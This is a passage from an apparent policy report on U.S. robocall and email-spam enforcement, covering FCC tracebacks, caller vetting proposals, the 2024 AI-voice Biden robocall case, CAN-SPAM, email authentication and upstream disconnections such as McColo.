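According to the August order, Summit Industries, Globe Tech Solutions and Alpha Stream filed in the database on the same day in April 2024 and received consecutive registration numbers. The FCC does not allege a connection, and this could be innocent, for instance if one agent handled the paperwork for all three. But a simple automated check could flag this kind of pattern for a closer look.

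### State lawsuits and what a carrier knew

State attorneys general can sue phone companies. NAAG's *Reply Comments of Fifty (50) State Attorneys General* (2026), filed with the FCC, lists seven such cases from 2020 to 2023 as examples of smaller phone companies helping to carry illegal calls. The defendants include Smartbiz Telecom in Florida, Startel Communications in Indiana, Articul8 in North Carolina and Avid Telecom, which a group of states led by Arizona sued in 2023.

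An important basis for these suits is the federal Telemarketing Sales Rule, which prohibits a company from substantially helping a telemarketer if the company "knows or consciously avoids knowing" that the telemarketer is breaking certain parts of the rule. The states have to show that the company knew what was happening, or had good reason to suspect it and chose not to find out. Showing that illegal calls crossed the company's network, or that the company was careless, is not enough.

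Tracebacks can help prove that a phone company knew about illegal calls, because the company learns from each request that somebody suspects a particular call. The states alleged that Avid had received more than 300 such notices, which would make it hard for Avid to claim ignorance. But a raw count can mislead, because an honest carrier that handles many calls will also appear in many traces. A court would need to know how much traffic the company carried and what it did after each notice.

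The FCC does not have to prove any state of mind to remove a company that ignores traceback requests. But a phone company can pass this simpler test by answering every request within 24 hours while still carrying scam calls for its customers. In July 2026, the FCC proposed making repeated appearances in tracebacks a ground for removal as well. This would close that gap but bring back the problem of treating large carriers fairly.

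### Why uncollected fines do not deter

In 2024 the FCC imposed one fine, for $6 million, under the main robocall and caller ID laws. Neither the FCC nor the Department of Justice collected any fines under those laws that year. The FCC relies on the department to pursue people who do not pay, and referred ten such cases to it between 2018 and the end of 2024.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. The expected cost of a fine is:

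fine × chance of being caught and fined × chance of collection

Suppose a small phone company makes $20,000 a month, or $240,000 a year, in profit from scam calls. Each year it has a 10% chance of being fined $2 million, and the government has a 5% chance of collecting the fine. These numbers are invented, but the 5% is generous given the collection record for 2023 and 2024. The expected annual cost of the fine is $2,000,000 × 0.10 × 0.05 = $10,000, or about two weeks' profit.

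The fine would have to be $48 million to match the year's profit, and a company of this size could never pay that. A larger fine can therefore be self-defeating because it is less likely to be collected, and if there is no chance of collecting it, its size makes no difference.

The National Consumer Law Center has suggested requiring companies in the database to post a bond or similar security that could pay for fines and court judgments. In the example, a $100,000 bond that the government could always collect would have an expected cost of $100,000 × 0.10 = $10,000, the same as the expected cost of the $2 million fine. But honest companies would have to pay for bonds too.

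Cutting the company off does not require collecting a fine. The company would lose the full $240,000 if it stayed off the network for a year, but only $20,000 plus the cost of setting up again if it came back under a new name after a month. With a 10% chance of being caught, neither loss would deter it. But unlike a fine, disconnection stops the company's calls for as long as it lasts, even if the threat deters nobody.

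### Companies that return, and companies that others keep serving

Keeping a company off the network is difficult because its owners can start another. In 2023 the FCC linked a phone company called One Owl Telecom to two others that had already received cease-and-desist letters. The three shared staff, internet addresses and customers. The Traceback Group has also told the FCC about sets of phone companies that appear to be the same business.

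Even a court order may not keep an illegal robocaller out of the business. Eight states sued John Spiller and others in 2020 over billions of illegal robocalls, and Spiller accepted a judgment that banned him from the robocalling business. The states later found that he had started at least four more companies, at least two of which sent or routed illegal robocalls. One listed his stepfather, who had no experience in telecoms, as its owner.

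The attorneys general argue that better vetting would probably have stopped Spiller's companies, because the phone companies that served them could have discovered the ban. That argument is weaker for the company in his stepfather's name, because a search of public records would have found the stepfather, who was not banned. The better clue was that Spiller could sign for the company's bank account, but a phone company would learn that only by asking for banking details.

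The FCC already bars a removed company from filing again without the agency's consent. It has now asked whether to ban owners and managers too, for one, three or five years or permanently, and whether to presume that a new filing is an evasion if the company shares owners with a removed one. It also recognises the risk of punishing unrelated companies that share an office or supplier with a removed company, or that buy its assets in good faith.

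Phone companies also keep doing business with known offenders. ZipDX told the FCC that 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls it had analysed, and 45 carriers for 90%. Twenty-five carriers would be about 0.2% of the companies in the database. This is one company's sample, and another sample might produce a different list, but it suggests that the industry could stop many illegal calls by watching a few companies closely.

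A few companies could carry most of the illegal calls at any one time, even though 275 companies were newly identified in 2024, if the companies involved keep changing. If so, a list of offenders is useful only if it is up to date, and a process that takes 13 months after the first notice is too slow.

Other phone companies waited for the regulator to act against SK Teleco. The National Consumer Law Center told the FCC that these companies kept accepting SK Teleco's traffic even after repeated tracebacks had alerted them to its part in scam robocalls. The FCC did not order them to stop accepting the traffic until June 2026. Like originating providers, these companies earned money from the calls.

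### Proposals to vet upstream phone companies

A phone company must already take "reasonable and effective steps" to ensure that the companies sending it calls are not using it to carry a high volume of illegal traffic. In May 2026 the FCC proposed to remove the "high volume" qualification and to specify the steps.

Before accepting another company's traffic, a phone company would have to collect its business records, bank details, a real street address and the names of everyone who owns at least 10% of it. It would need copies of the owners' and managers' identity documents. It would also have to ask about investigations in the past five years and whether another phone company had refused to serve the applicant. Then it would have to check the answers, speak to at least one owner or manager, and look for warning signs such as copied websites and stock photos of supposed employees.

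The checks would continue after the traffic began. If the evidence gave an objectively reasonable basis for concluding that the other company was likely to transmit illegal calls, the phone company would have to refuse or end service. A new safe harbour would protect reasonable decisions to do so, and the FCC is asking whether it can and should broaden that protection.

The word "reasonable" is meant to keep a phone company from ignoring obvious warning signs because it wants the revenue, or from using the rules as an excuse to cut off a competitor. A company about to lose service would get written reasons five business days in advance. The notice helps an honest company correct a mistake, but a dishonest company could use that week to move its traffic elsewhere.

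Some offenders may still avoid disconnection. The FCC mentions companies that mix illegal calls with legal ones, or that send illegal calls only in short, occasional bursts. It has asked whether a fixed percentage of suspicious calls should trigger disconnection. A fixed limit would be easier to enforce than a judgement about reasonableness, but scammers could keep their traffic just below it.

### Proposals to vet customers

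Vetting callers is a much larger job than vetting phone companies. The United States had 471 million retail phone connections in June 2024, compared with about 11,000 companies in the database. This is one reason the FCC proposed more detailed checks for upstream companies than for customers. Scale would also matter for AI companies, since a model provider has far fewer agent platforms to check than those platforms have operators.

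The April 2026 proposal for customers would require an originating provider to collect at least a name, a physical address, a government-issued identification number and a second phone number before a new customer could make calls, and again when a customer renewed. The FCC asked whether high-volume callers and other risky customers should have to provide more.

The attorneys general think this minimum is too low. They want phone companies to learn what a business does, why it needs the service and what its callers will say, and to check the answers before it can make any calls, even on a trial account. They also report growing use of "shelf companies", which are registered and left inactive for years so that a buyer can appear to have a long history. Checking the registration date would make such a company look more trustworthy.

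NAAG disagrees with reserving the fuller questions for high-risk customers, because phone companies have argued about who counts as one. It finds this "puzzling", since many of the same companies sell special "dialer" price plans for large numbers of short calls. A company that can recognise such traffic when setting prices can also recognise it when deciding whom to investigate. But that seems to support asking customers on dialer plans more questions, rather than asking every business the same ones.

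### Objections on cost, privacy and small companies

The FCC has asked whether stricter customer checks would burden small phone companies. The attorneys general acknowledge the costs but oppose any exemption, since scammers would look for the companies with the weakest checks. They say much of the work is cheap because an employee can phone the numbers a customer supplies, look up the business in a state register and see whether its address exists.

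They are probably right about exemptions, as the FCC's experience with the later signing deadline for small companies suggests. The claim about low cost is less certain. Simple checks will catch a false phone number, but detecting a shelf company or a relative acting as the owner takes more work. A small company with a few dozen business customers could manage that, while one with thousands of low-paying customers might struggle.

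The privacy objection is strongest for ordinary callers. A rule that covers every new and renewing customer would eventually leave phone companies holding identification numbers for much of the population, and those records would be valuable to the same criminals the rule is meant to stop. People without official identification or a second phone number could also have trouble getting service. The attorneys general see a benefit in letting police use the records to investigate other crimes, such as drug dealing and human trafficking, but for someone worried about surveillance, that is a reason to oppose the rule. The FCC has said it does not want its rules to create new risks for sensitive data, and has asked what safeguards it should require.

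These concerns matter less for upstream phone companies, which are businesses asking for access to a shared network. Their owners' identity documents still need protection, but there are far fewer such documents.

### New limits on access to phone numbers

The FCC adopted its rules on direct access to phone numbers in November 2026, but neither vetting proposal appears to have become a final rule by early December. The agency barred three Chinese companies from direct access: China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, according to Mack (2026), in *FCC bans Chinese firms from direct access to US phone numbers*.

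The FCC presented the ban as both a national security measure and a measure against robocalls. It may have little effect on scam calls, because a company that cannot get numbers directly may still get them through resellers. The FCC has noted that numbers can pass through several levels of resellers and that this partly enables robocalls.

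## The 2024 fake Biden call in New Hampshire

On the evening of January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's Democratic presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in which an AI clone of President Biden's voice urged them to save their votes for November. The caller ID showed the number of a woman who knew nothing about the calls.

Investigators later obtained emails, text messages and payment records that show how the call got from the AI tool to voters' phones. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, made the decisions. The software only supplied the voice, and no AI agent took part.

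### From a script to 9,581 calls

The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) against Kramer gives the timeline. On Friday, January 19, he asked Voice Broadcasting, a company that plays recorded messages to lists of phone numbers, to place about 25,000 calls on Sunday night. At 8:57 the next morning, he emailed a script to an acquaintance, a New Orleans magician who knew how to use AI tools. The magician made two audio versions with software from ElevenLabs, which sells synthetic voices, and sent them back at 10:13. Kramer's father paid the magician $150.

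Kramer wanted to display a New Hampshire number because people are more likely to answer a local call. Biden was not a declared candidate in the primary, so his supporters were running a write-in campaign. Kramer found the campaign treasurer's number in federal election filings. Fortune (2024) identifies her as Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state Democratic Party.

Kramer gave Voice Broadcasting the recording, the list of voters and Sullivan's number. With his permission, the company added a sentence telling people to call her number to stop further calls. It then dialled the voters using equipment belonging to Life Corporation, a company under the same ownership. Life passed the calls to originating providers, including Lingo Telecom, which put at least 3,978 of them on the phone network.

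Sullivan heard from the first confused voter at about 6:17 p.m., and Voice Broadcasting had placed all 9,581 calls by 7:12 p.m. A campaign that lasts about an hour ends before anyone can trace the calls.

### How investigators found each party

Sullivan complained to the state attorney general's office at 9:11 on Monday morning. Kramer sent the magician a link to a news story with the message "shhhhhhh", and later said that nobody could trace the calls because he had spoofed the number. He was wrong, because a traceback does not depend on the displayed number.

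| Party | Part in the calls | How investigators identified it | Date (days after the calls) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lingo Telecom | Put calls on the network | Traceback | By January 31 (10) |
| Life Corporation | Sent the calls to Lingo | Lingo's answer in the traceback | By January 31 (10) |
| Voice Broadcasting | Ran the calling campaign | Life's answer to a subpoena | February 7 (17) |
| Steve Kramer | Ordered the calls | Life's answer to a subpoena | February 7 (17) |
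| The magician | Made the recording | Told NBC News | February 23 (33) |

The January date is when the Traceback Group answered the FCC's subpoena, so the group may have finished the trace sooner. The trace led to Life, and investigators then needed Life's customer records to connect the call to Kramer. He admitted responsibility on February 26, three days after the magician spoke to NBC.

The phone companies could not identify the voice software from their records. Pindrop, a voice security company, analysed the recording and concluded that it came from ElevenLabs. Bloomberg reported on January 26 that ElevenLabs had suspended the account responsible. No phone regulation required the suspension, which came 11 days before the FCC ordered Lingo to stop carrying illegal robocalls. But it was too late to affect the calls, and it did not stop Kramer from hiring someone else with a different account.

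The FCC made a stronger threat in its February 6 order to Lingo. If Lingo did not deal with the illegal traffic within 48 hours, a safe harbour would let other phone companies refuse all its calls.

### Why Lingo vouched for the number

Lingo signed the calls at level A, as if it had verified the displayed number. According to the FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2024), Lingo relied on a one-page form from July 2021, in which Life declared that it would identify its customers and that it had a verified association with the numbers they used. Lingo did not check whether Life had such an association with Sullivan's number.

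Lingo's explanations conflicted. In February it told the FCC that a switch had "inadvertently" signed Life's calls at level A. Five weeks later it said it had verified the phone number through its contract with Life. In May it disclosed that it had given level A to 13,235 of Life's calls, more than the total Life had reported for the whole campaign. The FCC received that figure too late to check it.

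Lingo could point to the industry standard, which allows a phone company to rely on a business agreement as evidence that a customer may use a number, and Life had been a customer for 16 years. The company said publicly that it had complied with all federal rules and industry standards. The FCC replied that a blanket form could not transfer all responsibility for verification to the customer. That seems right, since a form signed in 2021 contained no evidence about a number that Kramer chose in 2024.

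The FCC proposed a $2 million penalty, or $1,000 for each of 2,000 calls that its staff had verified. In August 2024 Lingo settled for half that amount. The FCC's *Order* (2024) let it pay in four instalments over a year and imposed conditions for three years:

- Lingo may give level A only to calls from numbers that it supplied to the caller itself.
- It must collect records confirming the identity and address of customers who buy its internet phone lines, and check what their businesses do.
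- Before carrying another phone company's calls, it must confirm with the Traceback Group that the company has answered its traceback requests promptly for the past 12 months.
- It may not accept cash, gift cards or cryptocurrency as payment for carrying calls.

The first condition is stricter than the industry standard. It would have prevented the false attestation, but it also denies level A to honest businesses that get their numbers from another company.

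The FCC said that better checks "could have potentially limited the consequences", and later that they would likely have exposed the hoax. The weaker claim is more plausible. A check would have shown that Sullivan's number belonged to another company's subscriber, which would have ruled out level A. But Lingo could still have sent the calls at level B. Other phone companies would have been more likely to block the calls or label them as suspicious, but might still have delivered them.

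### The company that had the recording

Voice Broadcasting was better placed than Lingo to stop the calls. Before it dialled anyone, it had Kramer's name, the voter list, the false number and the recording, which it had edited.

The FCC's penalties did not cover this company, but a private lawsuit did. The League of Women Voters and three New Hampshire voters sued Kramer, Lingo, Life, and Voice Broadcasting. They dropped their claims against Lingo by agreement in March 2025. In May, Life and Voice Broadcasting accepted a *Consent Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire, 2025) that requires checks before each calling campaign. The client must sign a document for every number it wants to display, and software must confirm that the same client is using that number. An employee must then listen to the recording and approve or reject the campaign. If the employee finds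 a spoofed number or a threatening message, the companies must cancel the contract without a refund, stop serving the client, and alert the authorities.

These checks would probably have stopped Kramer's campaign. He would have had to sign a false statement about Sullivan's number, and an employee would have had to approve a recording in which the president seemed to discourage people from voting. Reviewing messages this way also takes little work, since one recording goes to thousands of people. But the judgment binds only these two companies, and Kramer could have looked for a calling service without these checks.

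### Kramer's penalty, acquittal and civil judgment

The FCC started Kramer's penalty at $1,000 a call, doubled it because his conduct was intentional and harmful, and multiplied by 3,000 verified calls to reach $6 million. Kramer did not contest the penalty. The FCC referred the case to the Department of Justice on December 3, 2024, according to its annual report to Congress, *Robocalls and Transmission of Misleading or Inaccurate Caller Identification Information* (2025). A year later, Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Kramer was still refusing to pay.

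A Belknap County jury acquitted the political consultant behind the calls on all charges in June 2025, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). He had faced 11 felony charges of voter suppression, each punishable by up to seven years in prison, and 11 lesser charges of impersonating a candidate. One defence argument was that he had not impersonated a candidate because the message did not include Biden's name and Biden was not a declared candidate, according to CBS News' *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*.

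The civil case required less proof, and Kramer did not appear. A magistrate judge's *Report and Recommendation* (U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire, 2025) proposed $7,500 for each of the three voters. The judge added $500 under federal law to $2,000 under state law and tripled the total because Kramer had acted knowingly. None of the three had believed the call, and all had voted. The court entered judgment in November 2025 and barred Kramer from similar schemes.

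Kramer refuses to pay this award too. He said he never responded to the lawsuit because a jury had already acquitted him, but the court had declared him in default in August 2024, ten months before the acquittal.

The voters' lawyers, in Free Speech For People's *League of Women Voters of New Hampshire v. Kramer*, call the ruling an important precedent for cases about AI and voter intimidation. Its value as precedent is limited because the court took the allegations as true when Kramer defaulted and assumed, without deciding, that private parties can sue under the relevant part of the Voting Rights Act.

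### The FCC's ruling and proposal on AI voices

On February 8, 2024, the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. That law requires callers to have the recipient's consent before using an artificial or prerecorded voice, with exceptions such as emergencies.

The ruling made little difference to calls like Kramer's, because he used a recorded message and the law already covered those. It matters more for software that composes and speaks its answers during a call, since such a call may contain nothing prerecorded.

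The FCC imposed the $6 million penalty under a different law, the Truth in Caller ID Act, which forbids displaying misleading caller information with intent to defraud or cause harm. A violation does not depend on what the caller says. If Kramer had displayed his own number, the FCC would have had no basis for this penalty, however convincing the voice was.

In August 2026 Club for Growth, a conservative political group, asked the FCC to let it call mobile phones with AI voices without the required prior consent. The FCC told Reuters that it had "zero plans" to act on the request, according to Token Runner's *Robocalls Before the Midterms* (2026).

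In August 2024 the FCC also proposed requiring callers to tell people when they were using an AI-generated voice, and to mention AI calls when they asked for consent. The FCC does not appear to have adopted a final rule by early December 2026.

An AI disclosure rule would help mainly with callers who intend to obey the law. FCC rules already required recorded calls to identify the caller, and New Hampshire required recorded political messages to name who paid for them. Kramer's message did neither, so he would probably have ignored an AI disclosure rule as well.

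### Would a duty on the voice company have stopped the calls?

The FCC penalised Kramer for displaying a false number and Lingo for vouching for it. Its rules did not cover ElevenLabs, which made the software but neither placed nor carried the calls. The League did not sue ElevenLabs either.

A duty to know its customers would not have helped ElevenLabs much before the calls. The customer was the magician, and Kramer told an interviewer that the magician did not know what the recording was for. ElevenLabs could therefore have checked the customer's identity and found a real person with no apparent plan to break the law.

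A duty not to clone prominent politicians' voices would have been more effective, because ElevenLabs could have applied it without knowing about Kramer. But if ElevenLabs had refused, Kramer could have tried another voice service, found someone to run an open-weight voice model at home, or hired a human impressionist. The recording had cost $150 and taken 76 minutes, and he received it about 32 hours before the calls began, so he had time for several attempts.

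Callers can switch phone companies too, but every call has to enter the network through a provider registered with the FCC, while a voice recording is a file that can come from anywhere.

The best reply is that even small obstacles discourage some people. Kramer relied on an acquaintance to make the recording, and if every well-known service had refused, making it would have taken more skill or money. That might stop someone acting on impulse, but Kramer had already written a script, booked the calls and set a time, so he would probably have looked for another way to make it.

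The case for a duty to keep records and answer investigators is stronger. ElevenLabs could have led investigators to the magician, who could have named Kramer. If it had identified the customer to them when Bloomberg reported the suspension, they might have reached Kramer about 12 days before Life named him.

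## Email spam: a weak law, strong mailbox providers and a few points of pressure

Congress passed the CAN-SPAM Act in December 2003, when many people feared that unsolicited advertising would make email unusable. The Act is still the main American law on commercial email, but mailbox providers have done far more than the courts to keep spam out. Unlike phone companies, they could block it without waiting for a regulator's permission.

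### What CAN-SPAM requires and who can sue

CAN-SPAM allows a business to email advertisements to people who haven't asked for them, but it must stop if they object. According to the FTC's guide for businesses, a commercial email must have accurate sender and routing information, an honest subject line, a postal address, a working way to opt out and a disclosure that it is an advertisement. The sender must honour an opt-out request within ten business days. Messages about an existing purchase or account are exempt from most of these rules, but their routing information must still be accurate.

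The maximum civil penalty is $53,088 per email. Some conduct can also lead to prison, such as sending spam through someone else's computer without permission or using false information to register multiple email accounts.

The people who receive the spam cannot sue under the Act. The U.S. Code gives enforcement to the FTC and other federal agencies, the states, and internet access providers harmed by the spam. A provider can claim up to $100 for each message with false routing information and up to $25 for most others. A state can claim up to $250 a message, and a court can triple either award. The Act also overrides state laws written specifically for commercial email, unless they deal with falsity or deception, so a state cannot require senders to get permission first.

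Companies other than the sender can also be liable. A business that lets others advertise its products in emails with false routing information is liable if it knew or should have known about the emails, expected to profit from them, and took no reasonable steps to prevent or report them. A company that merely supplies that business with goods or services is usually not liable unless it has actual knowledge of the emails and expects to benefit from them. This test is narrower than the one for phone companies under the Telemarketing Sales Rule, which also covers a company that deliberately avoids finding out.

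### What enforcement achieved

In the first two years, the FTC brought 20 cases under the Act, and the Department of Justice, state attorneys general and internet providers brought more than 30. The FTC's *Effectiveness and Enforcement of the CAN-SPAM Act* (2005), a report to Congress, judged the law effective because it gave prosecutors another tool and honest marketers rules to follow. When FTC staff tested 100 leading online merchants, all offered a way to opt out and 89% honoured the request. But these were well-known shops with reputations to protect, and were never the main source of spam.

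People were receiving less spam by then. AOL said its members got 75% less in 2004 than in 2003. The FTC said less spam was reaching inboxes mainly because filters had improved, and it acknowledged that spammers still hid behind hijacked computers, false domain registrations and foreign borders.

In August 2024, the security camera company Verkada agreed to pay $2.95 million over marketing emails that, among other things, lacked an opt-out. The FTC called this the largest penalty it had obtained for a CAN-SPAM violation. Verkada had sent more than 30 million commercial emails in three years, so the penalty came to about ten cents per email. Verkada was easy to find because it was a California company advertising its own products under its own name. The threat of a fine is as weak against a spammer abroad using a false name as it is against an overseas robocaller.

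### Why the FTC rejected a do-not-email registry

CAN-SPAM also required the FTC to plan a national registry of people who did not want commercial email, modeled on the Do Not Call registry, which had worked well against telemarketing. In June 2004 the FTC told Congress that an email version would fail.

The FTC had considered three designs for a do-not-email registry. The first was a registry of individual addresses, which spammers could use as a directory of working ones, so people who signed up might get more spam. The second, a registry of whole domains, would have no effect. The third would have sent all unsolicited commercial email through an independent company, which would deliver it only to addresses not on the list. The FTC thought this third design could devastate the email system.

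None of the three could be enforced against senders who could not be identified. The FTC's full report therefore made authentication a prerequisite for any registry. Meng Weng Wong, who founded the group behind an early authentication system called SPF, told eWeek that telemarketers obeyed the phone list because they would otherwise get caught. Without accountability, he said, an email list would be like a "do not break into my house list".

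Wong's comparison was fair in 2004, but the phone network later lost much of this advantage. Once internet calling made it cheap to display a false number from anywhere in the world, the Do Not Call list had the same weakness the FTC had found in a do-not-email list.

### One message through SPF, DKIM and DMARC

Three checks now provide most email authentication. Suppose a bank hires a mailing company to tell a customer that a new statement is ready. The message carries an "envelope" sender address, which mail servers use for tasks such as returning a message they cannot deliver, and a "From" address, which the customer sees. The basic email protocol does not require the two to match, and a sender can type anything in either.

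The first check is SPF (Sender Policy Framework). The owner of a domain, such as the bank's, publishes a list of the machines that may send mail for it. The list is in the Domain Name System (DNS), the public directory that computers use to look up domain names. The receiving server takes the domain from the envelope address, looks up that domain's list, and checks whether the connecting machine is on it.

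A pass proves that the envelope domain's owner authorised that machine. SPF doesn't check the From address, so a fraudster can put the bank's domain there and still pass by using their own domain in the envelope. Legitimate mail can also fail if the customer forwards all messages from an old account to a new one, because the forwarding machine will not be on the bank's list. Some domain owners list too many machines. *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025), a study of SPF settings, warns that this makes forgery easier, because anyone who can send from a listed machine can impersonate the domain.

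With DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the mailing company's server uses a private key to add a digital signature covering the body of the message and certain header lines, and names the domain taking responsibility. To check it, the receiving server fetches the matching public key from that domain's DNS records. A pass proves that the domain signed the message and that nobody has since changed the signed parts. The signature usually survives forwarding, though a mailing list that adds a footer can break it.

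DKIM does not prove that the signing domain matches the one in the From line. Its signature also does not cover the envelope's list of recipients, whereas a signed phone call includes the number dialled. A spammer who gets one message signed by a respected domain can therefore send exact copies of it to millions of other people.

DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) connects these checks to the domain the customer sees in the From line, as the Internet Society explains. A message passes if SPF or DKIM succeeds for a domain that matches the visible one. The bank also publishes a policy for how receivers should handle messages that fail: do nothing ("none"), put them in the spam folder ("quarantine") or refuse them ("reject"). It can ask for reports that show who is sending mail in its name.

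If the fake message displays the bank's exact domain, DMARC with a "reject" policy should stop it. But a fraudster can register a domain that looks like the bank's, set up all three checks correctly and pass them, because the checks confirm only that the message came from the domain it displays.

Authentication is therefore a poor way to tell phishing from legitimate email. *Characterizing the Networks Sending Enterprise Phishing Emails* (2024) examined billions of emails from 2020 and 2021. In January 2020, 10.4% of the phishing emails passed DMARC, while fewer than half of the legitimate ones did. Rejecting every email that failed would have blocked most legitimate mail. Authentication results were also the least useful input to the model the researchers built to tell the two apart.

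The dataset contained few phishing emails from large services such as Gmail and Outlook, whose mail routinely passes authentication checks. Cloudflare, which sells email security, reports that a much higher share of unwanted messages, 89%, passed. The two samples are too different to show a trend, but many attackers evidently pass the checks easily.

### Blocklists, port 25 and complaint rates

A receiving server also needs information about a sender's past behaviour. One source is a shared blocklist, such as those published by Spamhaus, a nonprofit that tracks spammers. When a machine connects, the server looks up the machine's internet address in the blocklist with a DNS query. If the address is listed, the server can close the connection before it receives the message. Each mail host decides whether to use the list, so Spamhaus does not block any mail itself.

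Refusing connections takes few resources, and it was already the main defence 20 years ago. Some internet providers told the FTC in 2005 that they blocked more than 80% of incoming mail this way, using their own lists of bad addresses among other methods. They then ran content filters on the rest. Some had begun to put doubtful messages in a junk folder, where customers could retrieve legitimate ones.

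Providers also acted on the sending side by closing the direct route that infected home computers used. The FTC estimated that these "zombies" sent 60% to 80% of spam. They connected to other companies' servers through port 25, the channel mail servers use to exchange mail, and so avoided any screening on their own provider's server.

In June 2004, an alliance of large technology companies recommended that providers block or limit this channel for ordinary customers and cap how much mail each customer could send. A zombie then had to use the provider's own server, where it soon reached the cap. One provider told the FTC that after it took both steps, the share of spam from zombies on its network approached zero. The FTC did not name the provider or publish its data, but the result is plausible because the rule doesn't require anyone to judge whether a message is spam.

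This inconvenienced the few customers who ran mail servers at home. The alliance suggested giving them other ports and limiting how much mail they could send. The bigger problem was that each provider could clean up only its own network, and there were thousands of others.

Providers had a reason to do this even without a legal duty. If one tolerated zombies, other companies would start refusing mail from its addresses. Its honest customers' mail would be refused too, and they would complain or leave. Originating phone companies didn't face this pressure for years, because the companies downstream mostly had to complete their calls.

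Recipients supply another measure of reputation when they click "report spam". Gmail calculates a daily complaint rate for each bulk sender. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* tells senders to stay below 0.1% and never reach 0.3%. Those limits are 10 and 30 complaints per 10,000 messages. The complaint rate measures whether people wanted the mail, which authentication cannot do.

### The bulk-sender rules of 2024 and 2025

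In October 2023, Google and Yahoo announced that bulk senders would have to authenticate their mail, let people unsubscribe with one click and keep complaints low. The rules took effect only four months later, in February 2024. Microsoft followed in 2025 with authentication rules for its consumer services, including Outlook.com and Hotmail. The table draws on a comparison in TechnologyChecker's *DMARC Adoption Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) and on the companies' own pages.

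| Mailbox provider | Who must comply | Authentication required | In force since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | Domains sending about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal accounts | SPF and DKIM, plus a DMARC record and a matching From domain | February 2024 |
| Yahoo Mail | Bulk senders, with no fixed number | DMARC record, and messages must pass DMARC | February 2024 |
| Outlook.com and Hotmail | Domains sending more than 5,000 messages a day to consumer accounts | SPF and DKIM, plus a DMARC record and a matching From domain | May 2025 |

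Gmail counts all mail from a domain and its subdomains together, so a sender cannot stay below the threshold by splitting its mail between them. A domain that reaches the threshold once remains a bulk sender permanently.

Google and Microsoft penalize senders differently. Google may delay mail that fails authentication, reject it or put it in the spam folder, and it sends an error code that identifies the problem. If a sender's complaint rate exceeds 0.3%, its mail is less likely to reach the inbox, and Google stops helping it with delivery problems until the rate has stayed below 0.3% for seven consecutive days. Google began stricter enforcement in November 2025. According to Microsoft's *Policies, Practices, and Guidelines*, Microsoft first sends mail that breaks its rules to the junk folder and may start rejecting it if the sender does not fix the problem. Microsoft's *Fix NDR error "550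 5.7.515" in Outlook.com* lists the records that rejected senders need.

Google's earlier experience suggested that such rules would work. In 2022 it began requiring some form of authentication for all mail to Gmail. *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* (Kumaran, 2023) reports that the number of unauthenticated messages users received then fell by 75%. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* cites Google figures showing a further fall of 65%, or 265 billion messages, in 2024 after that year's rules took effect. Valimail sells authentication services, so it has an interest in the rules' success.

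Those figures don't measure spam, because many of the missing messages may have been legitimate mail whose senders began to authenticate it. For scale, Gmail said in 2023 that it blocked nearly 15 billion unwanted emails a day. That is about 5.5 trillion a year, roughly 20 times the 265 billion.

The effect on senders is clearer. EasyDMARC's *2026 DMARC Adoption & Enforcement Report* found that, among the 1.8 million most popular domains, the share with a valid DMARC record rose from 29.1% in 2023 to 52.1% in early 2026. More than half of those records use the "none" policy, meaning the domain owner asks receivers to take no action against forgeries. Gmail, Yahoo and Microsoft all accept "none", and many domain owners have done only what these providers require.

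More than a third of senders surveyed by Mailgun, an email delivery company, had not heard of the Google and Yahoo requirements. Many of them may have been small senders to whom the requirements did not apply.

### Spam and phishing in 2026

Spam still makes up a large share of email, even though filters keep most people from seeing much of it. Kaspersky (2026), a security company, classified 45% of the world's email traffic in 2025 as spam. It also counted more than 144 million malicious or potentially unwanted attachments that year, up 15% from 2024.

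Phishing appears to be getting worse. The security company Proofpoint detected 1.5 times as much phishing worldwide as a year earlier and 4.5 times as much in Europe (Poireault, 2026, *Phishing Rises Three Times Faster in Europe Than Globally*). Detections can rise because a company finds more of what was already there, but other companies report similar findings. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026) describes a sharp rise at the end of September. In the break-ins Cisco's response team investigated from July to September, phishing was still the most common way attackers got in (Johnson, 2026, *IR trends Q3 2026*).

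Meanwhile, the authentication figures kept improving. TechnologyChecker reports that among messages Cloudflare scanned, the share from domains with no DMARC policy fell from 6.5% to 5.3% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Phishing can increase even as authentication spreads, because a phisher can authenticate a lookalike domain or take over a real person's account. The rules make it harder to forge a bank's address and easier to penalise a domain for its past behaviour, but they can't make a new domain trustworthy.

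### McColo: cutting off a host

Receivers act against spam at the end of its route, but companies further upstream can act too. In November 2008, two such companies disconnected McColo, a web host in San Jose, California.

McColo hosted the control servers for several large botnets, which are networks of infected computers controlled by one operator. Those computers, rather than McColo's own machines, sent most of the spam. Brian Krebs, then a reporter at the Washington Post, sent evidence about McColo's customers to the companies that connected it to the internet. Two of them, Global Crossing and Hurricane Electric, cut McColo off on November 11 without a court order.

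The infected computers stopped receiving instructions, and the world's spam fell by about two-thirds almost overnight, according to estimates Krebs reported at the time. The two companies' action caused a larger immediate drop than years of lawsuits had.

The drop in spam did not last. McColo briefly got back online a few days later through another network, and the operators of a botnet called Rustock used the time to move their infected machines to new control servers. When machines in a second botnet, Srizbi, lost contact, their software generated a series of new domain names and looked there for instructions. The security company FireEye worked out the names and registered them first, but it eventually stopped paying for them, and the operators regained control. By the second half of March 2009, a little over four months after the disconnection, Google's spam-filtering service was again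 receiving as much spam as before.

Four months of much less spam was still a benefit, and the disconnection cost very little. But the operators kept their infected computers, software and customers, and only had to find a new host. The FCC has the same problem with phone companies that return under another name.

### Click Trajectories: following the payments

A spammer who sells something also has to get paid. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues looked for the part of the spam business that would be hardest to replace. They collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam over three months in 2010 and visited the sites, focusing on those that sold medicines, imitation luxury goods and pirated software. Many sites that looked independent were shopfronts for the same few dozen sales programmes, which paid spammers a commission.

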